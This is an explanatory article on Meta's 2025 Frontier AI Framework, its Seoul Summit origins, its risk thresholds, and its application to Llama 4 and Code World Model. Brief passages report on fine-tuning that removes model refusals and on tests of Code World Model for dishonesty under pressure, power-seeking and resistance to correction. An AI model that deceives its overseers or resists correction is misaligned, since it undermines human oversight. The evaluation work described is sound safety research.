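# Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its Seoul safety commitment

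## What did Meta promise in Seoul, and why did it publish a framework in February 2025?

The Frontier AI Framework is a policy document from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It describes how Meta checks its most advanced AI models for catastrophic risks, and when it would release a model, withhold it or stop developing it. Meta published the document on 3 February 2025, following a promise it made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen AI developers agreed to write down what level of risk they would refuse to accept. Meta rewrote and renamed the framework in April 2026.

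The promise was more awkward for Meta than for most of the other signatories because Meta let anyone download its Llama models and had based much of its public case for AI on doing so. OpenAI and Google mostly kept their best models on their own servers.

### Frontier AI and open weights

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Meta (2025) uses the same wording in the opening section of its framework, but its glossary limits the term to models that "exceed" the most advanced ones and that Meta is developing for release or deployment. A model that only matched its best rivals would therefore fall under the framework by the opening definition but not by the glossary's.

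A language model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Every request then passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can block some requests, suspend abusive accounts, and fix or withdraw the model when someone finds a fault.

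A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone can download the file, run it on their own hardware and pass it on, and the developer cannot change or recall those copies. Users can also train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Most do so for ordinary reasons, such as making a model better at legal or medical text, but fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. A company can reverse a bad decision about an app within hours, but it cannot undo the release of weights, so it must rely almost entirely on checks made before release. Meta acknowledged part of this difficulty in the framework, where it listed better methods of monitoring open models after release among the research still to do.

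"Open weights" is a more exact name for this practice than "open source", the term Meta prefers, because a model can have open weights and still come with a restrictive licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricts how people may use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

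In the framework, Meta uses "release" for any way of giving access to a model and offers three examples. A closed deployment keeps the model inside the company or its products, a limited release gives it to a small set of trusted outside partners, and a full release makes it available to the world for open research and development. The list omits public APIs, the usual way Meta's competitors sell their models, which suggests that Meta was thinking mainly in terms of downloads at the time.

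### What the companies promised

The idea of setting danger levels in advance was about a year old when the companies met in Seoul. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that the first company policy followed that September. Around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government recommended something similar. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine practices for developers, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", under which a company sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific mitigations at each.

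This became a joint pledge on 21 May 2024, when Britain and South Korea, the hosts of the Seoul summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names the sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government last updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

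The text has eight numbered commitments. In plain words, each company undertook to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where suitable.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models come.
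3. Explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by securing weights it has not released.
4. Lay down what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left after mitigations, would stay below the line.
5. Keep investing in its ability to do all this.
6. Adhere to the first five commitments, with internal roles, responsibilities and resources to match.
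7. Tell the public how it is carrying them out, except where disclosure would raise risks or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government.
8. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The fourth commitment contains the strongest promise. "In the extreme", the companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. The force of this promise depends on the second commitment, which lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from trusted actors including governments "as appropriate". A company may define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. The main requirement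 for precision in the UK government text is that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Each company therefore sets the thresholds, assesses its own model against them and judges whether its mitigations are good enough.

The commitments do not forbid open weights. The third calls for strong security around "unreleased" weights, which implies that companies will release others. Thresholds may depend on how a model is deployed, so a company could, but need not, set a stricter one for a downloadable model than for the same model behind an app.

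The companies were to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the summit in France. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they announced the changes and gave reasons.

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and the text names no body to check them and sets no penalty for a missed deadline. Earlier experience gave some reason to doubt that companies would keep them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment, but that by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Asked by the magazine when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible British department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".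 Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledge in the UK government press release but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Governments have since adopted some of those measures. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 calls for similar frameworks and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. In February 2025 Meta had no such duty in the United States. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a comment by the Center for AI Policy, an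 American advocacy group, noted that nothing in the country required Meta to keep its own safety promises.

### Meta's case for giving models away

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's statement for the Seoul announcement. He pointed to Llama 3, which Meta had released that spring, and to safety tools for developers who build on it. He said that "democratizing access to this technology is essential" and hoped for "continued streamlining of international initiatives". He did not mention thresholds or stopping development, whereas several others quoted in the same release, including Bengio and METR's founder Beth Barnes, singled out the promise to halt or the commitment to draw red lines.

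Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, made the argument at length in an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, published alongside a new model, Llama 3.1. Pigman (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist*, described him as an unexpected convert who had set himself against OpenAI and Google. Zuckerberg argued that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) because it would spread the benefits of AI widely and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also gave a business reason. Years of building apps under Apple's rules had convinced him that Meta should not depend on a competitor's closed platform.

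Analysts also pointed to a commercial motive. Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, has no cloud-computing business through which to sell access to a model, the Columbia Journalism Review reported, so it gains if other firms' clouds host Llama and developers build on it. This motive does not refute the argument about power, but it means Meta had a financial interest, as well as a principled one, in how strictly it set any limit on release.

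Critics objected that anyone can use a published model. GZERO Media listed fraud, disinformation and non-consensual sexual images among the likely uses by criminals, and added that foreign adversaries would have "unfettered access too". Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had already written to Meta. By July 2025 Zuckerberg sounded more cautious, writing of the risks of superintelligence. He later argued for broad distribution again in an essay that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered in August 2026.

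### The announcement of 3 February 2025

Meta released the framework a week before the Paris summit, with a short newsroom post titled *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). The post opens by citing the Seoul commitment as the reason for the release, but it has a section defending open source before it describes any risk.

Meta began with competition and innovation, arguing that free access to powerful and often expensive technology "levels the playing field" and lets more people build useful products. It then turned to national security, in much stronger language than Clegg had used in May. Open-sourcing AI "is not optional", it said, because it is "essential for cementing America's position" as a leader in technology, economic growth and security. Meta then discussed the global race to build AI and concluded that the United States needs a "balanced approach to risk assessment" that encourages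 innovation.

The security argument is the hardest to reconcile with the framework, which deals with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If American open models become the world's standard, the United States may gain influence over how others build AI, but its adversaries will have the same models. Techzine's *Meta will not disclose high-risk and highly critical AI models* mentioned an earlier allegation that an adversary had already used Llama to develop a military chatbot. Meta does not weigh the benefit against this risk in its post.

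Meta's last argument, which concerns safety directly, is that when researchers everywhere can examine a model, the company learns from their independent assessments and gets better at anticipating risk. This has some merit, since outsiders with the weights can run tests that no app or API allows. But because their findings come after the release, they can improve Meta's judgement about its next model and can do little about a dangerous ability in the one people have already downloaded.

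The framework has the same two purposes. In it, Meta promised to keep the risk of catastrophic outcomes "within tolerable levels" and to stop development in the extreme case. Meta also said it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem" and would consider a model's benefits alongside its risks.

### How the press read it, and who else had published

Reporters focused on the framework's limits on developing and releasing models and skipped most of its argument for openness. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* contrasted the document with Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* gave a more sober account of when the company would stop work, restrict access or hold a model back. Techzine overstated the policy when it reported that Meta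 would "never" make high-risk models public. Under the framework, Meta keeps such a model inside the company until mitigations reduce its risk to the lowest of three levels, and may then release it.

The Center for AI Policy called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned so hard for open source. It also observed that Meta had not made the concession entirely by choice. That seems right, since Meta had already accepted the principle in May 2024, when it agreed not to deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below the threshold. The February 2025 framework added detail about which dangers would count and what Meta would do at each level of risk.

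Techzine relayed the view that Meta published the framework to answer critics of its openness, and suggested that it might also be reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models had caused a sensation in the preceding weeks and appeared to have few safeguards. These motives may have affected the framework's tone, but they aren't needed to explain its date, because the Seoul deadline was a week away and Meta cited the commitment.

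Meta was one of the companies that published some kind of document by that deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs by August 2024, when METR compared the three. By March 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, adding those of Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI to these four. It gave no publication dates for most of them, so the count does not show which companies were on time. xAI's policy was still a draft, and the version METR linked is dated 20 February. Only seven of the twelve policies, including Meta's, set conditions for halting a model's development, although every signatory had promised to do so in Seoul.

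Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu certainly missed the deadline. In December 2025, METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed all four as having published no framework, along with 01.AI and MiniMax, which had signed later. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded in November 2025 that Meta had signed the commitments and published a framework, but that the extent of implementation was unclear.

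A company could publish on time and still fall short of what it had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. It gave none of them more than a B-minus and found that ten, including Meta, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

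## How did the 2025 framework decide whether a model could be released?

Under the 2025 framework, Meta judged a model by how much it would help someone carry out one of a short list of attacks, compared with the tools that person already had. The model's general capabilities mattered only as a reason to examine it more closely.

### From plan to decision

Meta divided the process into three stages: plan, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. In the planning stage, it recorded what it expected of the new model, including its abilities, intended uses and benefits, and the computing power it would need. It then picked a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to compare the new model against during training and to help choose tests and mitigations. If Meta expected the model to go well beyond the current frontier, it would look for new dangers before building it.

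Threat modelling means working out who might use a model to cause a catastrophe and by what steps. Meta planned to hold periodic workshops for this, with outside specialists where relevant. The workshops produced threat scenarios, each with a set of "enabling capabilities" that the model would need to carry it out. Meta published short examples of these capabilities but withheld the detailed steps, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

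Meta first tested an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, for the capabilities needed to carry out the scenario. It called this an "absence validation test". If the model lacked those capabilities, it could not carry out the scenario, and training continued. If the model had them, Meta would test whether it could complete the scenario. Other methods included red teaming, in which people try to get the model to behave harmfully, and uplift studies, which measure how much the model improves people's performance at a task. Meta typically repeated its tests near the end of training. It did not set a standard group of tests or a pass mark because it thought the science was too immature for either. Instead, it left the judgement to expert deliberation.

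Meta then applied mitigations, which could include fine-tuning, misuse filters, checks against sanctions lists, blocking by region, and staged release. Staff assessed the residual risk and passed their findings to a leadership team, which could ask for more tests, demand more mitigations or approve the release. Outside experts could take part where Meta thought it appropriate, but senior managers at the company made the final decision.

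### Six catastrophes

Meta set its thresholds by starting from the harm and working backwards, an approach it called "outcomes-led". Some other companies set theirs by capability, so that a model crosses a line when it can do a certain thing. Under Meta's approach, the ability to find software flaws would not in itself make a model too dangerous to release. Meta argued that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, and that a list of outcomes will stay current for longer than a list of abilities.

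An outcome had to meet four criteria to get onto the list:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can bring about the outcome today, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools.
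- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

Six outcomes passed, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical and biological weapons. The cybersecurity outcomes were a fully automated break-in at a company with first-rate defences; the automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them; and widespread economic damage from long-running scams conducted at scale. The chemical and biological outcomes were the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill; the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, to highly skilled groups; and the development of biological weapons with new properties by such groups.

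In cybersecurity, a break-in or software attack counted only if the model could do it either in a short time or for much less than criminals charge on the black market.

### The three thresholds

Each threshold came with a decision, a limit on who could use the model, and further work for Meta to do.

| Threshold | What the model does | Decision | Access and security | Further measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
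| Critical | It would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario that could suffice for a catastrophic outcome, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable | Mitigate towards moderate where possible; look for remaining barriers to the catastrophe; resume only with adequate mitigations or after reclassification |
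| High | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any such scenario in full | Do not release | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft | Mitigate until the risk is moderate |
| Moderate | It gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release strategy | Depends on test results and the release strategy |

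To "uniquely enable" a scenario, a model had to be "an essential controlling factor", meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. The Center for AI Policy found the word "uniquely" unclear. In 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this test with the question of whether a model would "substantially contribute".

Uplift is a comparison between two groups of people trying the same task, one with the model and one without. Meta specified that the group without the model may use existing resources "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Meta gave no figure for how much uplift is "significant".

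A model could also leave the critical level without being changed. Meta reasoned that a threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so an attacker whose model could complete that part might still face another obstacle. Meta would pause development and hold a new threat-modelling exercise to look for one. If it found a further barrier, it would add it to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the model could then move down to high. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate mitigations.

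This is somewhat reasonable, because being able to culture a microbe is not the same as being able to use it as a weapon. But it let Meta respond to a model crossing its most serious threshold by changing the threshold. The move from critical to high would not by itself permit a release, but it would allow Meta to keep developing a model that could already do something the company had once listed as potentially sufficient for catastrophe.

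### An automated scam, at each level

Meta's scam scenario shows how the levels work in practice. It involves "pig butchering", in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a stranger's trust and then talks them into handing over their savings, often for a fake investment. People already do this by hand, but in the scenario a model would do all of it, from grooming victims across several platforms to evading detection and moving the money, for much less than the black-market price. The model would need to be able to carry out long tasks alone, using planning, tools and ordinary software interfaces.

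Suppose a new model writes charming messages in thirty languages but loses track of its victims after a few days and cannot manage accounts. Fraudsters can already get similar messages from other models, so the uplift over existing tools is small. Meta would rate the model's risk as moderate and could publish its weights.

Now suppose the model can keep hundreds of conversations going for weeks, far better than anything else available, but people still have to open the accounts and launder the proceeds. The model provides significant uplift but not full execution, so the rating is high. Meta would confine the model to a core research team while looking for mitigations.

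Meta would classify a model as critical if it could run the whole scam operation cheaply, no other model could, and Meta had no way to contain the risk. Meta would then stop development and consider whether anything else would prevent the scam from causing widespread economic damage. If it concluded that banks' fraud checks would stop most of the payments, it could add a scenario about defeating those checks and reclassify the model as high.

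If a competitor's model can already run the same scam, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it and so is not critical. Meta's model does not fit the definition of high either, because that level covers models that cannot carry out any scenario in full. Its uplift might be small enough for a moderate rating when measured against a baseline that includes the competitor's model.

### What this meant for open weights

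The thresholds were the same for closed, limited and full releases, but Meta said it would check whether a model's risks stayed within them under the planned form of release. It said it would give the test version the tools and scaffolding (supporting software that lets a model run programs or work through long tasks) that an attacker might add. It could also consider the attacker's budget and access to computers, laboratories and restricted materials.

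In principle, this made open release harder to justify. In the scam example, if the model ran only on Meta's servers, Meta could limit the number of conversations per account, which might reduce the risk to moderate. Meta could not enforce that limit on downloaded copies, nor the filters and regional blocks on its list of mitigations.

The framework also favoured openness by having Meta weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below critical risk. Meta admitted that estimates of both are partly subjective. On a plain reading, benefits could not justify releasing a high-risk model, since Meta had ruled that out. They could still influence how Meta released a moderate-risk model, and perhaps how generously managers read the word "significant" in a borderline case.

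The uplift baseline probably mattered more. In 2024 Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helped novices and experts carry out simulated cyberattacks, compared with using the internet without a language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the uplift was insignificant. The 2025 definition added existing AI models to the baseline, which makes significant uplift harder to find. This comparison fairly measures the danger one more release adds, because attackers can also use the other models. But each open release then raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could lead to a dangerous model even if none of them provided significant uplift on its own.

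### Llama 4

Meta's next major release came two months after the framework. On 5 April 2025, Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters, and previewed a larger model called Behemoth. Meta said in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that it was holding Behemoth back because the model was still training, not because of any risk. The announcement describes data filtering, safety training and automated red teaming, but does not mention the framework or its thresholds.

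The model card, the technical summary that accompanies the weights, comes closer. NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* (2025), which reproduces it, has a section on "critical risks". For chemical and biological weapons, Meta used expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out attacks. For cyberattacks, it used threat modelling to identify the necessary capabilities, then set challenges for Llama 4 and peer models. The method and some of the vocabulary match the framework's, but the card gives no scores for these tests and no rating of moderate, high or critical.

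Meta found that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", according to a passage quoted in the *Meta Transparency Report*, an assessment of the company's disclosures by Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University research centre. The quoted passage has no equivalent statement for chemical and biological weapons. Stanford CRFM gave Meta credit for disclosing its thresholds and the risks it considered, but none for disclosing the results of its risk assessments, the effect of its mitigations or the names of any outside evaluators.

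It is unclear whether the framework applied to the Llama 4 models. Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and did about as well as DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding, performance that might not meet the glossary's narrower definition of frontier AI. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had rated Llama 4 as moderate risk or considered it outside the framework.

### The Code World Model report

Meta disclosed far more about a smaller model, Code World Model (CWM), which writes computer code and reasons about it. CWM has 32 billion parameters and, according to its technical report, *CWM* (2025), outperforms open-weight models of similar size on software engineering. On 24 September 2025, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and Meta released the weights under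 a license that limits them to non-commercial research (Meta, *Code World Model License*, 2025).

The argument for release was comparative. The team ran CWM through a series of automated tests alongside three models that anyone could already download: Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If CWM was no more capable than these, publishing it would give attackers little that they lacked. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a later-dated copy of the text, has the full results, of which these are a selection:

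| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, multiple choice | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private software-exploitation tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Practical virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
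| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at a task, with fifteen minutes per attempt, and needed only one success to pass. On every test in the table, at least one of the three other models matched or outscored CWM, though CWM did not always come last. It beat two of them at finding errors in protocols, for example. Meta concluded that CWM was within the moderate threshold.

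This applies the framework's uplift baseline, and the result depends little on what a model can do in absolute terms. In virology, CWM scored slightly above the human expert baseline of 22%, but this did not count against release because gpt-oss-120b scored much higher. The comparison is reasonable if the models already released are tolerably safe, but Meta did not establish that they were. One of them was Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released without publishing comparable results. The method also cannot clear a model that is more capable than every open model, which is when a release decision matters most.

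Meta also designed the tests around only four of the framework's six outcomes, leaving out large-scale scams and novel biological weapons. The cybersecurity tests did not include a realistic corporate network, although a break-in at a well-defended company was one of the outcomes being assessed. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges this limitation, and also that the team may have underestimated the models' abilities because the models had only simple tools.

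Meta also tested CWM for honesty under pressure, which was not on the framework's list of catastrophes. Based on final answers alone, CWM was honest in about 45% of the cases where the testers could establish what it knew, compared with 87% for gpt-oss-120b. The team also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction. It reported finding nothing concerning but withheld the results, saying the research was too immature to interpret.

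The most serious omission for an open-weight release was fine-tuning, which an attacker could use to remove the model's refusals or improve its harmful skills. Meta left this out because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the framework, which covers state actors and well-resourced, highly skilled groups. A single expert could also retrain a model and post the altered copy for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers test for risks specific to open release instead of borrowing methods designed for closed models, and warns that the gap between a model's abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. Meta's team said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations of open models.

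## Did the 2025 framework keep the Seoul promise, and was it adequate?

Meta kept the most visible part of the Seoul promise by publishing a framework before the Paris summit. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for "fulfilling their commitments", whereas The Midas Project found that Meta had not fulfilled every part. Both can be right, because the companies promised to publish a framework and also agreed on what it should cover.

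| Seoul commitment | What Meta wrote in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Tests on an early checkpoint, usually repeated near the end of training, and a review of residual risk before release | Complies, but sets no testing schedule |
| 2. Set thresholds and explain them | Three levels, six outcomes and eight threat scenarios, with reasons for the approach | Complies in form; outsiders cannot tell when a model crosses a line |
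| 3. Explain mitigations and secure unreleased weights | A short list of example techniques, and limits on access at each level | Complies in form |
| 4. Say what happens at a threshold, and stop if necessary | No release at high risk; no further development at critical risk | Complies, with loopholes |
| 5. Keep investing in risk management | Three research priorities: better tests, better mitigations and monitoring of open models | Complies in form |
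| 6. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Staff review, then a decision by "a leadership team" | Vague on roles, silent on resources |
| 7. Inform the public, and share more with trusted bodies | Model cards, research papers and guides for developers | Partly complies; silent on sharing more with governments |
| 8. Explain what part outsiders play | Outside experts help to assess risks where Meta thinks fit | Complies on risk assessment; silent on adherence |

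The commitment on thresholds is the hardest to judge. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the UK government text does not say who should be able to do this. Meta can make the assessment itself through expert deliberation, but outsiders cannot because Meta named no test result that would put a model at one level rather than another. Meta had also promised input from trusted actors, and it mentioned "engagements with governments, external experts, and the wider AI community" but named none of them.

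Meta came closest to the Seoul wording in its promise to stop development. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. They gave Meta 50% for its policy on halting development, the highest score, which only Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI matched.

Meta fell furthest short on responsibilities and resources. It left the release decision to "a leadership team" and the final judgement on uplift to "senior-level decision-makers", without specifying anyone's post, and it did not mention staff numbers or money. Stelling and colleagues found that G42 listed the four posts on the board that oversees its frontier models, which cover responsible AI, technology risk and legal affairs. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving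 training and deployment decisions. Meta may have made similar appointments internally, but it had promised to tell the public how it was carrying out this commitment.

On transparency, Meta planned to keep sharing "relevant information" about how it develops and tests models. It did not promise to publish a model's risk level or test results, so it could omit both for Llama 4 without breaking its own rules. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, at least for major deployments.

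The Seoul commitment on involving outsiders is easy to meet, since companies need only explain how, "if at all", they do so. Meta explained how it involves outsiders in threat modelling, red teaming and judgements of uplift. The only outside input it mentioned on the framework's adequacy was general contact with other companies, academics and governments. It did not say whether anyone outside Meta would check that it was following the framework.

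### What the framework left out

The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta considered only misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. It found this strange given that experts expected AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be a major trend. The omission was also unusual, since eight of the twelve policies in METR's March 2025 comparison covered loss of control, autonomous models, models that deceive their developers, or the automation of AI research. The exceptions were Meta's, G42's, Cohere's and Nvidia's.

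Meta's best defence is that it wanted to focus on the most urgent dangers instead of a wide range of "theoretical risks" that its models might never present. The framework does mention deception as something that could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research as something that could make a model more capable. Meta also left room to add outcomes in "entirely novel risk domains". The Seoul commitments do not list the risks a framework must cover, so the omission did not break the promise.

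Leaving out these risks was still a weakness, because Meta never explained which of its four criteria they failed to meet. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI used very similar criteria and did track AI research and development as a risk.

### How high were the thresholds?

A model reached Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still qualify if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. Under Meta's glossary, a model would not qualify if a rival model had the same ability. Whether the experts' ability matters depends on the scenario. Two of the chemical and biological scenarios involve attackers of low or moderate skill, so it should not matter there that experts could act without the model.

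The argument for this test is that withholding a model does little good if attackers can use another one. Other companies had made similar allowances. Anthropic, for example, said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed an equally dangerous model without them, but it would then also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate. Meta did not commit to either step. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standards can lead the others to lower theirs.

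The uplift baseline has the same problem because it rises as companies release better models. Anthropic avoided this in one of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to METR, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with its model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A fixed baseline shows how much the danger has grown since that date, though it could lead a company to withhold a model that gives attackers nothing new. Meta could have measured uplift against both a fixed baseline and a rising one.

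The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have "all" the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so the framework would miss one that helped with a single important step. This is true of the critical level but not of the high level, which requires only significant uplift. The real gap is in the testing, because an uplift study would be the natural way to find such a model, and Meta said only that its further evaluations "may include" one.

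High and critical risk may be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose a model can break into a well-defended company's network, but a person has to restart it whenever it gets stuck. Meta would have to decide whether the model was carrying out the attack or only helping with it, and the framework has no rule for how much human help separates the two.

Meta could also avoid the critical label by changing its plans, because the label applies only when it cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". If a model were too dangerous to publish, Meta could propose offering it through an app with strict filters, which might make the risk acceptable and let development continue. This is a legitimate way to reduce risk, and the Seoul commitments allow it, but it means that Meta would rarely have to stop development. For open weights, the line between moderate and high matters more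 than the line between high and critical, since Meta would not publish a model at either of the top two levels. Whether a model counts as moderate or high depends on the word "significant".

Meta did not put a number on that word, saying the science of evaluation was immature. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 0% for quantitative risk thresholds, but no company scored above 25%. The numbers other companies published have problems too. xAI set a limit for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but this doesn't show how to tell whether a model would cause that harm. Magic, which makes coding models, chose 50% accuracy on a coding benchmark as the trigger for its commitments. Anyone can check that figure, but it measures coding skill rather than the ability to do harm.

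Meta's objection to numbers is therefore fair, but Meta could have been more precise. One of its scenarios covers unknown software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Meta could have built a test around that figure and published what result would count as high risk.

### Security and self-assessment

For models at the critical level, Meta promised protection against hacking and theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". No company can guarantee perfect security, and Meta was at least candid that cost would play a part. But it attached no such condition to the less dangerous models at the high level, so on a literal reading, cost could limit protection only for the most dangerous models.

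It is hard to know what this condition would rule out, because the only security measure Meta described was limiting who had access. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for its security measures. Amazon, which wrote nearly three pages on security and named its encryption standards, scored 74%. Security matters even for a company that publishes most of its weights, because the models it withholds for safety reasons are the ones it least wants copied.

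The objection that Meta judges itself applies to every part of the framework. The Center for AI Policy concluded that self-governance alone was insufficient and called for binding, independent safety evaluations. Meta could reply that the Seoul commitments left these judgements to the companies, and that most other companies kept control of them too. Seven of the twelve companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

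Some competitors had accepted more scrutiny than Meta. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic planned roughly annual outside reviews, though only of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI's board could reverse its managers' decisions. Meta could have adopted any of these measures without waiting for better tests.

California law now puts some outside pressure on large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Proving one would be especially difficult if a company had left its thresholds as open to interpretation as Meta did in 2025.

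### How outsiders scored the framework

The SaferAI study, first posted in December 2025, is the most detailed assessment of the framework's text. Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on 65 weighted criteria, which they grouped into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | Meta | Median company | Best company |
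|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

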